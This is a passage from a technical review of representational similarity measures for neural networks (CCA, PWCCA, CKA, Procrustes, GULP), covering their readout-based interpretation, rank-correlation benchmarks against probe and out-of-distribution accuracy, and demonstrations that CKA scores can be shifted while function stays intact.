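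PWCCA's drawback is that its score can depend on which representation supplies the weights. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ share a direction with variance 1 in $X$ and 0.01 in $Y$, and each also has a noise direction, with variance 0.01 in $X$ and 1 in $Y$. If each direction corresponds to one neuron, PWCCA is 0.91 with weights from $X$ and 0.09 with weights from $Y$. Linear CKA uses the variances from both representations and gives 0.01.

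PWCCA is also close to linear regression, an older method. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both PWCCA's correlations and the dot products in its weights produces $R^2$, the linear regression score from their layer-matching check. In the example with ten shared directions, $R^2$ is 0.92 and PWCCA is 0.53.

Regularized CCA limits how far whitening can stretch low-variance directions. The ridge version is the family described in the last section, where components with variances well below $\kappa$ lose influence. The normalized score for the example with ten shared directions is as follows.

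| $\kappa$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams et al., 2021) uses another form of partial whitening, which replaces each component's standard deviation $\sigma_i$ with $\alpha\sigma_i + (1-\alpha)$. It then computes the Procrustes angle between the resulting representations, which gives CCA at $\alpha = 0$ and Procrustes at $\alpha = 1$. Unlike the usual CCA and CKA distances, this angle satisfies the triangle inequality, so two representations close to a third can't be very far from each other. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a similarity of only 0.27, so half the whitening still causes most of the overreaction.

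Both versions require a choice of parameter, and a good choice depends on how strong the noise is.

### CKA and CCA as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain this choice in terms of what a linear decoder can extract. They consider a target $z$, which assigns a number to each of the $n$ inputs, and a readout $Xw$, which is a weighted sum of neurons that tries to reproduce it. The best weights maximize

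$$\frac{1}{n} z^{\top} X w - \frac{1}{2} w^{\top} G_X w.$$

The first term rewards a match with the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix $G_X$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^{*} = \tfrac{1}{n} G_X^{-1} X^{\top} z$, so the readout is

$$X w^{*} = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{n} X G_X^{-1} X^{\top}.$$

The same steps for $Y$ give $Yv^{*} = K_Y z$. The dot product of the two readouts, $z^{\top} K_X K_Y z$, measures how well they agree on one target. Now average over random targets whose values have unit variance and are uncorrelated from one input to the next. The average agreement is $\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y)$, and normalizing it gives

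$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\lVert K_X \rVert_F \, \lVert K_Y \rVert_F}.$$

CKA and CCA both follow from this formula and differ only in the penalty.

**Penalizing the size of the weights gives CKA.** If $G_X = bI$ for some constant $b$, the penalty is proportional to $\lVert w \rVert^2$ and $K_X$ is proportional to $XX^{\top}$. The constants cancel, leaving the normalized overlap of the two tables of dot products, which is linear CKA.

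**Penalizing the size of the output gives CCA.** With $G_X = C_X$, the penalty is proportional to $\lVert Xw \rVert^2$, and

$$K_X = X (X^{\top} X)^{-1} X^{\top} = Q_X Q_X^{\top}.$$

The average agreement is then $\lVert Q_Y^{\top} Q_X \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared canonical correlations. For two layers of width $p$, the normalization divides this sum by $p$, which gives the mean squared correlation rather than the mean correlation.

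CKA and CCA treat low-variance directions differently because they penalize readouts differently. To produce an output with a variance of 1, a readout needs a weight of 10 on a direction with a variance of 0.01, but a weight of only 1 on a direction with a variance of 1. CKA's penalty is 100 times as large for the low-variance direction, so the best readout mostly ignores it. CCA's penalty is the same for both directions because the two outputs are the same size.

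Adding the two penalties gives $G_X = C_X + \kappa I$, which corresponds to ridge regression. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to define a distance based on how much the predictions from two representations differ. The distance reduces to a CCA distance at $\kappa = 0$ and is related to CKA when $\kappa$ is large, apart from the normalization. For any positive $\kappa$ it is zero only if the representations differ by a rotation or reflection, whereas at $\kappa = 0$ it is unchanged by any invertible linear map.

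Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest difference in predictions over all targets of limited size, but their formula adds up the squared differences over a complete set of orthogonal targets. This sum is an upper limit on the largest squared difference. For two unrelated one-neuron representations at $\kappa = 0$, the formula gives 2, while the largest squared difference is 1. Harvey and colleagues show that the finite-sample version of GULP equals the average squared difference over their random targets.

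The two groups who studied ridge versions disagree about the free parameter. Kornblith and colleagues thought it made the meaning of similarity more ambiguous. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider it an advantage because it lets researchers compare networks at different resolutions. They found that larger values produced coarser groupings of image models. The readout interpretation supports their view because it gives the parameter a definite meaning, the strength of the penalty on large weights, but it doesn't determine how strong that penalty should be.

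Assuming uncorrelated targets is also a strong assumption, because such targets can give two nearly identical photographs completely different values, which few real tasks do. The average can also be high even when the readouts don't agree at all on some targets. In the example with ten shared directions, if the target follows one of the first network's noise directions, the second network's readout is zero. CKA is still 0.999 because the first network's readout for this target is also very small.

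Researchers can replace the random targets with ones they care about. *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2025) used one person's brain responses to 1,000 images, recorded from visual area V4, as targets. It compared representations from 56 trained and untrained image networks and from other people's brains. For the trained networks, these targets produced groupings similar to CKA's, so assuming uncorrelated targets made little difference for those networks.

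### What Procrustes distance guarantees

Procrustes distance isn't an average over readouts, but it limits how far apart they can be. Harvey and colleagues prove this for representations normalized according to the penalty. With CKA's penalty and a suitable constant $b$, these are the ordinary normalized matrices. Let $d$ be their squared Procrustes distance $d_{\mathrm{Proc}}$, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between readouts, $\mathbb{E}\lVert Xw^{*} - Yv^{*} \rVert^2$. Then

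$$\frac{d^2}{R} \le D \le \frac{4d - d^2}{R},$$

where $R$ is the participation ratio of $K_X - K_Y$, which roughly counts the directions over which the difference is spread. Since $R$ is always at least 2, $D$ can't exceed $2d$. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts are close on average.

The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, because $D$ can be tiny even when $d$ is considerable if $R$ is large. In the example with ten shared directions, the difference is spread evenly over 180 noise directions, 90 from each network, so $R = 180$. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.165, but $D$ is only 0.00015. With the same Procrustes distance and $R = 2$, $D$ would be at least 90 times as large. Procrustes distance is therefore sensitive to many small differences that barely affect the average readout under CKA's penalty.

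A small Procrustes distance doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because CKA also divides by the size of the readouts. In the earlier example of a layer with one large component and 900 small ones, deleting the large component lowers CKA to 0.29, even though the squared Procrustes distance is only about 0.10 and $D$ about 0.01. CKA is low because the difference between the readouts, though small in absolute terms, is large compared with the readouts themselves.

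### How the penalty trades sensitivity for specificity

A heavy penalty on large weights makes a measure more specific to the extent that differences between seeds lie in low-variance directions, because penalized readouts hardly use those directions. The same penalty makes the measure less sensitive to the loss of a low-variance direction that a probe needs. Without a penalty, the measure responds to the loss of any direction, but also to noise in any direction. Boix-Adserà and colleagues conclude from their own experiments and those of Ding and colleagues that full whitening does more harm than good.

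The ridge parameter $\kappa$ lets researchers choose a point between these extremes. For a target that follows component $i$, with variance $\lambda_i$, the readout reproduces a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \kappa)$ of the target, which is half when $\lambda_i = \kappa$. If the functional standard is a probe trained with a ridge penalty, using the same $\kappa$ in the similarity measure makes both rely on roughly the same directions. An almost unpenalized probe can use components with very little variance, so matching it requires a low $\kappa$, which makes the score sensitive to noise again.

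Researchers could also choose $\kappa$ by running the seed and deletion tests at several values. They would then need to evaluate the chosen measure on other networks and tasks, since a parameter tuned to pass two tests will do well on them.

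## Scoring measures by rank correlation with function

The seed test and the deletion test have no exact pass mark, and both assume that changing the seed doesn't matter, which is only roughly true. Ding and colleagues therefore went on to score each measure by how closely its distances between representations follow measured differences in their function. A measure scores higher if it responds to a seed change that altered function, whereas the seed test would have penalized that response.

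### The four steps

The procedure needs a functional score $f$ that assigns one number to each representation, such as the accuracy of a probe. For a distance $d$, it runs as follows:

1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some respect, such as layer depth, seed or the number of deleted components.
2. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, $A$.
3. For each of the others, $B$, compute the distance $d(A,B)$ and the functional difference $\lvert f(A)-f(B)\rvert$.
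4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the functional differences.

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. It therefore needs no detection threshold, and it works for measures with different scales. Ding and colleagues report two versions. If there are $n$ representations besides the reference, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of representation $i$, Spearman's coefficient (without ties) is

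$$r_{\mathrm{S}} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of representations and counts the pairs that both lists put in the same order, $C$, and in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{K}} = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and unrelated lists give about 0. Kendall's is easier to interpret. A value of 0.4 means that the two lists put 70% of the pairs of items in the same order, because $(1+0.4)/2 = 0.7$.

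### An example with five representations

Suppose we have five representations and three similarity measures, P, Q and R. Representation A has the best probe accuracy, so it is the reference.

| Representation | Probe accuracy | Functional difference | Distance under P | Under Q | Under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reference | 90% | – | – | – | – |
| B: same layer, another seed | 89% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
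| C: next layer, same network | 85% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| D: distant layer, same network | 70% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| E: A with most components deleted | 60% | 30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| **Spearman** | | | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Kendall** | | | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Measure P is too sensitive to the seed. It ranks B as the most distant representation when it should be the closest, which shifts each of the others by one place. The squared rank differences are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so Spearman's coefficient is $1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. Measure Q does not detect the deletion and ranks E as the closest representation when it should be the most distant. Its squared rank differences are 1, 1, 1 and 9, so its coefficient is also $-0.2$. Measure R only swaps B and C.

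P and Q fail in opposite ways but get the same score. The coefficient is lower when a measure lacks either specificity or sensitivity, but it doesn't show which one is missing. To find out, we have to know what varied in the set, so one benchmark is not enough.

### The benchmarks

Ding and colleagues built four benchmarks, some with several functional scores. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for each, averaged over layers where they tested several layers separately. They couldn't compute PWCCA for the image classifiers.

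| What varies | Representations | Functional score | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer depth | 120 from BERT base | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed, layer depth | 120 from BERT base | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Training seed, layer depth | 70 from ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Training seed, layer depth | 70 from ResNet-14 | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
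| Pretraining seed, deleted components | 140 from BERT base at each of 5 layers | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | 100 from BERT base at each of 12 layers | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | 100 from BERT medium at each of 8 layers | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | 100 from BERT medium at each of 8 layers | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
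| Training seed | 100 from ResNet-14 at each of 14 layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

(The paper's summary table prints 0.041 for CKA on CIFAR-10C, but the detailed results in its appendix show that this is Kendall's coefficient for Procrustes.)

### Layer depth and seed

The 120 language representations come from all 12 layers of ten BERT base models with different pretraining seeds. CKA and Procrustes distance each put about 84% of the pairs in the same order as the QNLI probe, compared with 78% for PWCCA. PWCCA comes last on both probes, as we would expect from its failure on the seed test.

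PWCCA still reaches 0.76 and 0.83 after failing that test so completely, probably because the benchmark penalizes this particular error only lightly. Of the 119 representations compared with the reference, only 11 come from the reference's own network. If a measure wrongly placed all 11 closer to the reference than anything in another network, but ordered the other 108 perfectly, its Spearman coefficient would still be about 0.8. The error would be much more serious than the coefficient suggests for a researcher who compares layers within one network with layers of another.

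For images, Ding and colleagues trained probes on the 14 layers of five ResNet-14 classifiers for two other tasks: sorting small photographs into 100 categories (CIFAR-100) and reading house numbers (SVHN). The correlations are much lower than for BERT, and they give no reason to prefer either CKA or Procrustes, because the order of the two depends on the coefficient. Spearman's puts CKA slightly ahead on both tasks, while Kendall's puts Procrustes ahead, by 0.376 to 0.359 on CIFAR-100 and 0.272 to 0.255 on SVHN.

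### Deleted components and seed

The second benchmark is the deletion test without a threshold. Its 140 representations are 14 versions of one layer from each of the ten BERT base models, ranging from the intact layer to one with 767 of its 768 components deleted. Averaged over layers 8 to 12, the rank correlation with function is 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA.

CKA's score is still high for a measure that didn't detect a deletion in the last layer until 97% of the components were gone. This is partly because rank correlation has no detection threshold, so even a tiny increase in distance counts if it puts two representations in the right order. CKA would probably also have scored lower with evenly spaced deletion levels. Half of the 14 versions have lost at least 650 components, and four have lost more than 97%, so the set contains many of the extreme deletions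 that CKA can detect.

### Fine-tuned models and HANS

The third benchmark uses the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI. The functional score is accuracy on sentence pairs like the doctor-and-lawyer example, which a model can't classify correctly from shared words alone. These pairs come from HANS, a dataset that tests whether models rely on shortcuts. The shortcut here is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first.

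A model that always follows the shortcut would score 0% on these examples, and guessing would give 50%. Ding and colleagues report accuracies from 0 to nearly 60%, while McCoy and colleagues report 5% to 55%. The 100 models were reasonably consistent on the other five main categories of HANS, so this category has the most variation in accuracy for a similarity measure to detect.

All three measures correlate with accuracy on HANS, and their distances put between 66% (CKA) and 71% (PWCCA) of the pairs in the right order. Because the models differ only in their fine-tuning seed, part of the measures' sensitivity to seeds must reflect real differences in function.

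This doesn't refute the evidence against PWCCA from the seed test, which compared models with different *pretraining* seeds. PWCCA has the lowest score in every benchmark where the pretraining seed varies along with layer depth or the fine-tuning seed.

HANS accuracy is measured for the whole model, but Ding and colleagues computed the distances one layer at a time, so we can see in which layers the differences show up. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for five of the 12 layers.

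| Layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

In the middle layers the three measures score about the same, with CKA slightly ahead of Procrustes in layers 6 and 7. CKA's low average comes mostly from the later layers. This is probably because fine-tuning makes the last layers separate the three possible answers (implies, contradicts, neither), and all 100 models do this in much the same way on ordinary sentences. If this separation takes up the largest components, CKA gives little weight to the smaller ones in which the models differ.

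The correlation may also reflect a simple split into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the models that do well on these sentences and those that do badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of possible weights where the error stays low. Suppose a measure could tell which basin a model lies in but ordered the models within each basin at random. If a fraction $a$ of the models lies in one basin, the measure's expected Spearman coefficient is $3a(1-a)$, which is 0.75 for two equal groups and 0.56 if one group has a quarter of the models. A measure could therefore reach the observed averages of 0.46 to 0.57 without tracking differences in accuracy within either basin.

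Ding and colleagues point out that they computed the distances on ordinary MNLI sentences, and they conclude that similarity measures can detect out-of-distribution differences without access to out-of-distribution data. Computing the distances doesn't require such data, but step 2 picks the reference model by its accuracy on HANS, so someone without out-of-distribution data wouldn't know which model to measure the distances from.

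### The challenge sets

No measure does well on the fourth benchmark, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for future measures. For the language part, they took ten BERT medium models (eight layers of 512 neurons) with different pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each on MNLI ten times, using different seeds. They tested the resulting 100 models on two sets of sentence pairs, one that requires understanding antonyms and one that requires reasoning about numbers.

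On the numerical test, the distances put only 51% to 54% of the pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50%. Of the 24 combinations of layer and measure, four are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results are better on the antonym test, where 18 of the 24 are significant. But these calculations treat the 100 models as independent, which they aren't, so the evidence is weaker than the significance results suggest.

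In the image experiments, Ding and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-14 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The classifiers' accuracy on normal test images barely varied (mean 90.2%, standard deviation 0.2%). CIFAR-10C contains the same kind of image with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. The correlations, averaged over the 14 layers, ranged across corruption types from −0.225 to 0.171 for Procrustes distance and from −0.145 to 0.161 for CKA.

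One explanation Ding and colleagues suggest is that accuracy varied less here than on HANS, which leaves less for a measure to detect. This can't fully explain the results, because accuracy on images with altered contrast still ranged from roughly 40% to 65% across seeds, yet contrast had the most negative correlations of any corruption. A negative correlation here means that models closer to the reference tended to differ from it slightly more in accuracy than distant ones did.

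Their other explanation, which applies only to the language models, is that it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at the same time. If the pretraining seed affects the representations more and the fine-tuning seed affects stress test performance more, then the distances mostly reflect the pretraining seed, which matters less for that performance.

The design could also be a handicap because it compares one layer at a time, while accuracy is a property of the whole network. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) developed versions of CKA and the related measure distance correlation that combine several layers of each network into a single comparison. They report better results than existing measures on out-of-distribution accuracy.

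### How far the scores support Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance performs most consistently across the language benchmarks. It ranks first of the three measures only on the antonym test, but it ranks second on all the others and is never more than about 0.05 behind the best measure. CKA leads on layer depth but falls 0.12 behind on deleted components and 0.11 behind on HANS. PWCCA leads on deleted components and HANS but falls 0.11 behind on the QNLI probe.

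The averages over the six language rows are close, at 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. They depend on the mix of tasks, and layer depth counts twice because it has two probes. If we average within each of the four benchmarks first, Procrustes still has the highest average (0.611), but PWCCA (0.588) ranks above CKA (0.570).

The comparison also leaves out mean CCA. Ding and colleagues focus on PWCCA because they found it far better, but their appendix supports this only for deleted components, where mean CCA averages 0.753. On HANS, mean CCA averages 0.581, higher than any of the three main measures. It also beats PWCCA on layer depth, with 0.849 on the QNLI probe and 0.857 on the SST-2 probe. The significance values printed beside these two layer-depth numbers are impossible for correlations so strong, which suggests that a sign was reversed in the calculation, so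 they need checking, though the HANS result does not have this problem.

### The choice of reference

Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate representation as the reference because models can be inaccurate in many different ways. A model with low accuracy may be far from the good models and even farther from other bad ones that make different mistakes. If such a model were the reference, a large distance could accompany a functional difference of zero, and the scoring would penalize a measure for correctly reporting that distance.

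The drawback is that every distance is measured from one network. If the best model is unusual, its distances to the others may have little to do with their accuracy. This is one possible reason for the negative correlations on images with altered contrast. Repeating the calculation with several good models as references would show how much the scores depend on this choice.

In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues dropped the reference network and correlated similarity with the accuracy difference over all pairs of models. The results no longer depend on one network, but the comparison again includes pairs of models with equal accuracy and different mistakes, a problem Ding and colleagues wanted to avoid.

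### One functional number at a time

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of a model's behavior. Two models that each get 40% of the HANS examples right have a functional difference of zero, even if they succeed on entirely different sentences.

ReSi shows how much the choice of functional measure can affect the correlation. Klabunde and colleagues used both the difference in accuracy between two models and the share of individual examples on which they give different answers. For the same representations from BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2, the correlation for Procrustes was −0.14 with the accuracy difference and 0.48 with the share of differing answers. The correlation for CKA was −0.06 and 0.51, respectively, while PWCCA's was negative with both measures, at −0.33 and −0.22.

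Noise in measured accuracy probably contributes to this. The MNLI development set, on which McCoy and colleagues measured in-distribution accuracy, has 9,815 examples. Two equally good models that disagree on a tenth of them could easily differ by 0.3 percentage points by chance. That is as large as the typical difference between BERT base models with different seeds, so a ranking of such models by accuracy is largely random. HANS avoids this problem because the models' accuracies on it are so far apart.

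We shouldn't expect even a perfect measure to reach a correlation of 1, because a similarity score has to reflect every important way in which representations differ, while $f$ captures only one. Almudévar and Ortega found the same asymmetry in their experiments. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability of nearly equal task accuracy approached 1, but nearly equal accuracy was also common among pairs with low representational similarity. Ding and colleagues therefore look for measures that do consistently well across many functional scores.

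Ding and colleagues argue against replacing the similarity measure with the difference in two representations' accuracy on a few probes, because a small set of probes would miss differences that nobody thought to test. They note that representations with similar probe accuracy often belong to models with very different out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Shared seeds and statistical significance

The benchmarks contain 30,480 data points by Ding and colleagues' count, but these come from only about 300 networks. The 120 representations in the layer-depth benchmark come from ten networks with 12 layers each. If one network is unusual, all 12 of its layers may be unusual together, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. The same applies to the deletion benchmark, in which 14 versions of a layer share a seed, and to the BERT medium models, ten of which share each pretraining seed. Standard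 significance tests assume independent data, so they overstate the certainty of such results.

Ding and colleagues therefore tested differences between measures only on HANS, where each model has its own fine-tuning seed. They used the bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary. For each layer, they drew 100 models at random from the 100, allowing repeats, took the most accurate model in the draw as the reference, and computed the three correlations. They repeated this 2,000 times. They counted the difference between two measures as significant if the middle 95% of the resampled differences excluded zero.

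The main text states that all pairs of measures differ significantly at most layers, and it ranks PWCCA above Procrustes and Procrustes above CKA. The intervals in the appendix support the full ranking in only about a third of the layers. PWCCA and Procrustes are both clearly ahead of CKA in layers 8 to 12. PWCCA is clearly ahead of Procrustes in layers 9, 11 and 12, and in layer 10 the interval starts at 0.0. No difference between any two measures is clear in layers 1 to 7.

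The bootstrap also partly tests whether the ranking depends on the choice of reference. A bootstrap sample omits any given model about 37% of the time, so more than a third of the repetitions used a different model as the reference. The bootstrap can't show whether the ranking would hold for a different pretrained BERT, because all 100 models share the same one.

For the layer-depth and deletion benchmarks, a researcher could draw whole networks instead of single representations. With only ten networks, the intervals would be wide, and CKA's lead of about 0.015 over Procrustes on layer depth would probably not be statistically significant.

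### Later rankings

Later comparisons with more measures and models support Procrustes distance as a good choice, but not as the best one in every setting. In ReSi, no measure was best across all six tests. CKA ranked first of 24 measures on language models, eighth on image models and 11th on graph models, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets and checked whether models with similar representations also behave alike, for example by making errors on the same images. The average correlation with behavior was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.22 for CCA. Their models included untrained networks, which are easy to tell from trained ones by their behavior, and Procrustes separated the two groups far better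 than CCA did. Some of Procrustes's advantage may therefore come from distinguishing trained from untrained networks, and Bo and colleagues did not fully explore finer distinctions, such as differences between seeds.

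## Changes that leave function intact but move the score

Varying the random seed is an imperfect control for specificity, because a new seed sometimes changes what a network can do. A stricter test is to alter a representation in a way that provably preserves function and check whether the similarity score changes. Preserving function can mean that a newly trained linear probe does equally well or, more strictly, that the network's outputs stay the same.

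### Moving a group of points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that a simple change of this kind can make linear CKA very low. Take a centered representation $X$ and treat each row, which encodes one input, as a point in space. Leave a subset $S$ of the points in place and move all the others by the same distance $c$ in the same direction. If $X'$ is the result, then

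$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \mathrm{CKA}(X, X') = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar x_S \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}.$$

The terms, all computed before the move, are:

- $\phi$, the fraction of points that stay in place
- $\bar x_S$, the mean of those points
- $\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2$, the average squared distance of all points from the center, which equals the total variance
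- $\mathrm{PR}(X)$, the participation ratio, a rough count of the high-variance directions

After a long move, almost all the variance in $X'$ comes from the gap between the moved and unmoved points. CKA then depends on how large a part that gap already played in $X$. We can see this by rewriting the limit with $\bar x_T$ as the original mean of the points that move:

$$\frac{\phi(1-\phi)\lVert \bar x_S - \bar x_T \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

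The numerator is the variance in $X$ due to the difference between the two groups' means. Neither formula includes the direction of the move.

Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions. They drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose center was 1.1 units away along the first axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. Half of the points stay in place, so $\phi/(1-\phi) = 1$. Centering puts the mean of the unmoved cube 0.55 units from the origin, which gives $\lVert \bar x_S \rVert^2 = 0.3025$. Each coordinate of a unit cube has a variance of 1/12, so the total variance is $1000/12 + 0.3025 = 83.6$, and the participation ratio is 987. The limit is therefore

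$$1 \times \frac{0.3025}{83.6} \times \sqrt{987} = 0.11.$$

In the experiment, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, even though no point had moved relative to the others in its cube and the cubes were still separate.

The next table shows how linear CKA and Procrustes similarity should change with the distance moved, according to their formulas, if the move is perpendicular to the first axis.

| Distance moved | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
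|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.06 |

CKA falls to 0.20 after a move of 11 units, less than the typical distance of 12.9 between two points in the same cube. It falls early because the move puts a lot of variance into one direction and CKA squares the variances. Procrustes similarity starts to fall later but eventually falls further. Mean CCA stays above 0.999 throughout because the move affects only one of the 1,000 directions.

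Replacing linear CKA with a nonlinear version doesn't reliably help. RBF CKA replaces the dot product of two points with a similarity that decreases with the distance between them, at a rate set by a bandwidth. Its score also fell below 0.2 after the move when the bandwidth was the median distance between points or half of it. At a fifth of the median, the score didn't change, but Kornblith and colleagues had found this setting much less informative.

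### A single outlier

The theorem also applies when only one point moves. If that point starts at a typical distance from the center, the limit is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}/(n-1)$. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though the two representations are identical on the other 9,999 inputs.

The outlier has to move a long way to have this effect. In the same example, it would need to be about 32 times as far from the center as a typical point to lower CKA to roughly 0.7, and 100 times as far to lower it to 0.1. Davari and colleagues also found that CKA fell only at relatively large distances when they moved single points in a trained image classifier's representation.

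Measures that use only the order of distances limit the effect of outliers. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose counting how often two representations agree on which of two points is closer to a third. They prove that altering one of $n$ points changes this score by at most $3/n$, or 0.0003 for 10,000 inputs. The bound rises to about 0.06 if 2% of the points change. If half of them change, as in the cube experiment, it is 0.875, which guarantees very little.

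### Classes that stay separable

In the cube experiment, a long move in a random direction could carry the second cube across the plane that originally divided the two, so a probe might need retraining. Davari and colleagues show that CKA can fall just as far when the original classifier still works. Suppose a linear classifier separates $S$ from the other points by checking whether $\langle w, x \rangle$ exceeds a threshold. If the direction of the move $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, then

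$$\langle w, x + cv \rangle = \langle w, x \rangle.$$

Every point keeps its score, so the classifier makes the same decisions with the same margins (the distances between the classes and the boundary), however far the points move. Similarly, if all the weight vectors in a network's next layer are perpendicular to $v$, moving the points along $v$ doesn't change the output.

They tried this on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the last layer before the output, using 10,000 training images, and it separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the representations of one class at a time in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved representations quickly dropped to about zero, while a single linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

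Davari and colleagues also multiplied the cube data by random invertible matrices, a change that a linear probe can undo. CKA again dropped to about zero, probably because the matrix entries had a nonzero average, which makes one direction of the product dominate. With an average of zero, the CKA formula gives about 0.7.

### Networks trained to show a chosen CKA map

The changes so far were made by hand, but training can produce them too. Researchers often summarize a network with a CKA map, a grid showing the CKA between every pair of its layers. Davari and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further to match a target map while keeping its outputs the same. They minimized

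$$L_{\text{outputs}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \ln\cosh\left(M_{ij} - M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{outputs}}$ penalizes departures from the original network's outputs, $M$ is the current map, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. They lowered $\gamma$ whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far and raised it otherwise.

The table shows the percent accuracy of the original and retrained networks. The corrupted images are from CIFAR-10C, which none of the networks were trained on.

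| Target map | Convolutional network | Same network, corrupted images | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 85.9 | 66.0 | 88.7 |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4 | 65.7 | 88.3 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 | 66.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 65.5 | 85.2 |

The convolutional network lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy on either set of images. It also learned maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. But making all the layers dissimilar lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by 3.5 points, and doing the same with RBF CKA at a narrow bandwidth lowered the convolutional network's by 4.2 points.

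These results weaken conclusions based only on the map of similarity between layers. Earlier work had found a block of highly similar layers in very wide networks and used it to explain how they differ from narrow ones. Davari and colleagues took image classifiers two to five times as wide as usual and retrained them to match the map of a standard-width classifier. The block disappeared, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points.

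Retraining seems to have worked by the mechanism described in the theorem. In the network with similar layers, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that some images from one class had moved far from all the others, although the objective didn't require this. If the same images are far from the rest in two layers, the gap dominates both tables of dot products and CKA approaches 1. An outlying group can therefore raise CKA if it appears in both representations, or lower it if it appears in only one.

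Networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. The first term of the objective makes this less likely, but Davari and colleagues don't report how often the original and retrained networks agreed on individual images.

### Strong noise that the output ignores

Strong noise can distort CKA scores, much as weak noise can distort CCA scores, as an earlier section showed. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found this problem while looking for different solutions to the same task. They penalized each new recurrent network for resembling an earlier one. When the penalty used CKA, a network could avoid it by copying the old solution and adding strong activity in directions orthogonal to its output weights.

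They worked out how low CKA can go. Suppose the original activity $X$ has $k$ dimensions, and the copy contains the same activity plus independent noise in many other neurons. As the noise grows, each input's activations in the copy become similar only to themselves, so the copy's table of dot products approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. The overlap of $XX^{\top}$ with the identity is $\lVert X \rVert_F^2$, which gives

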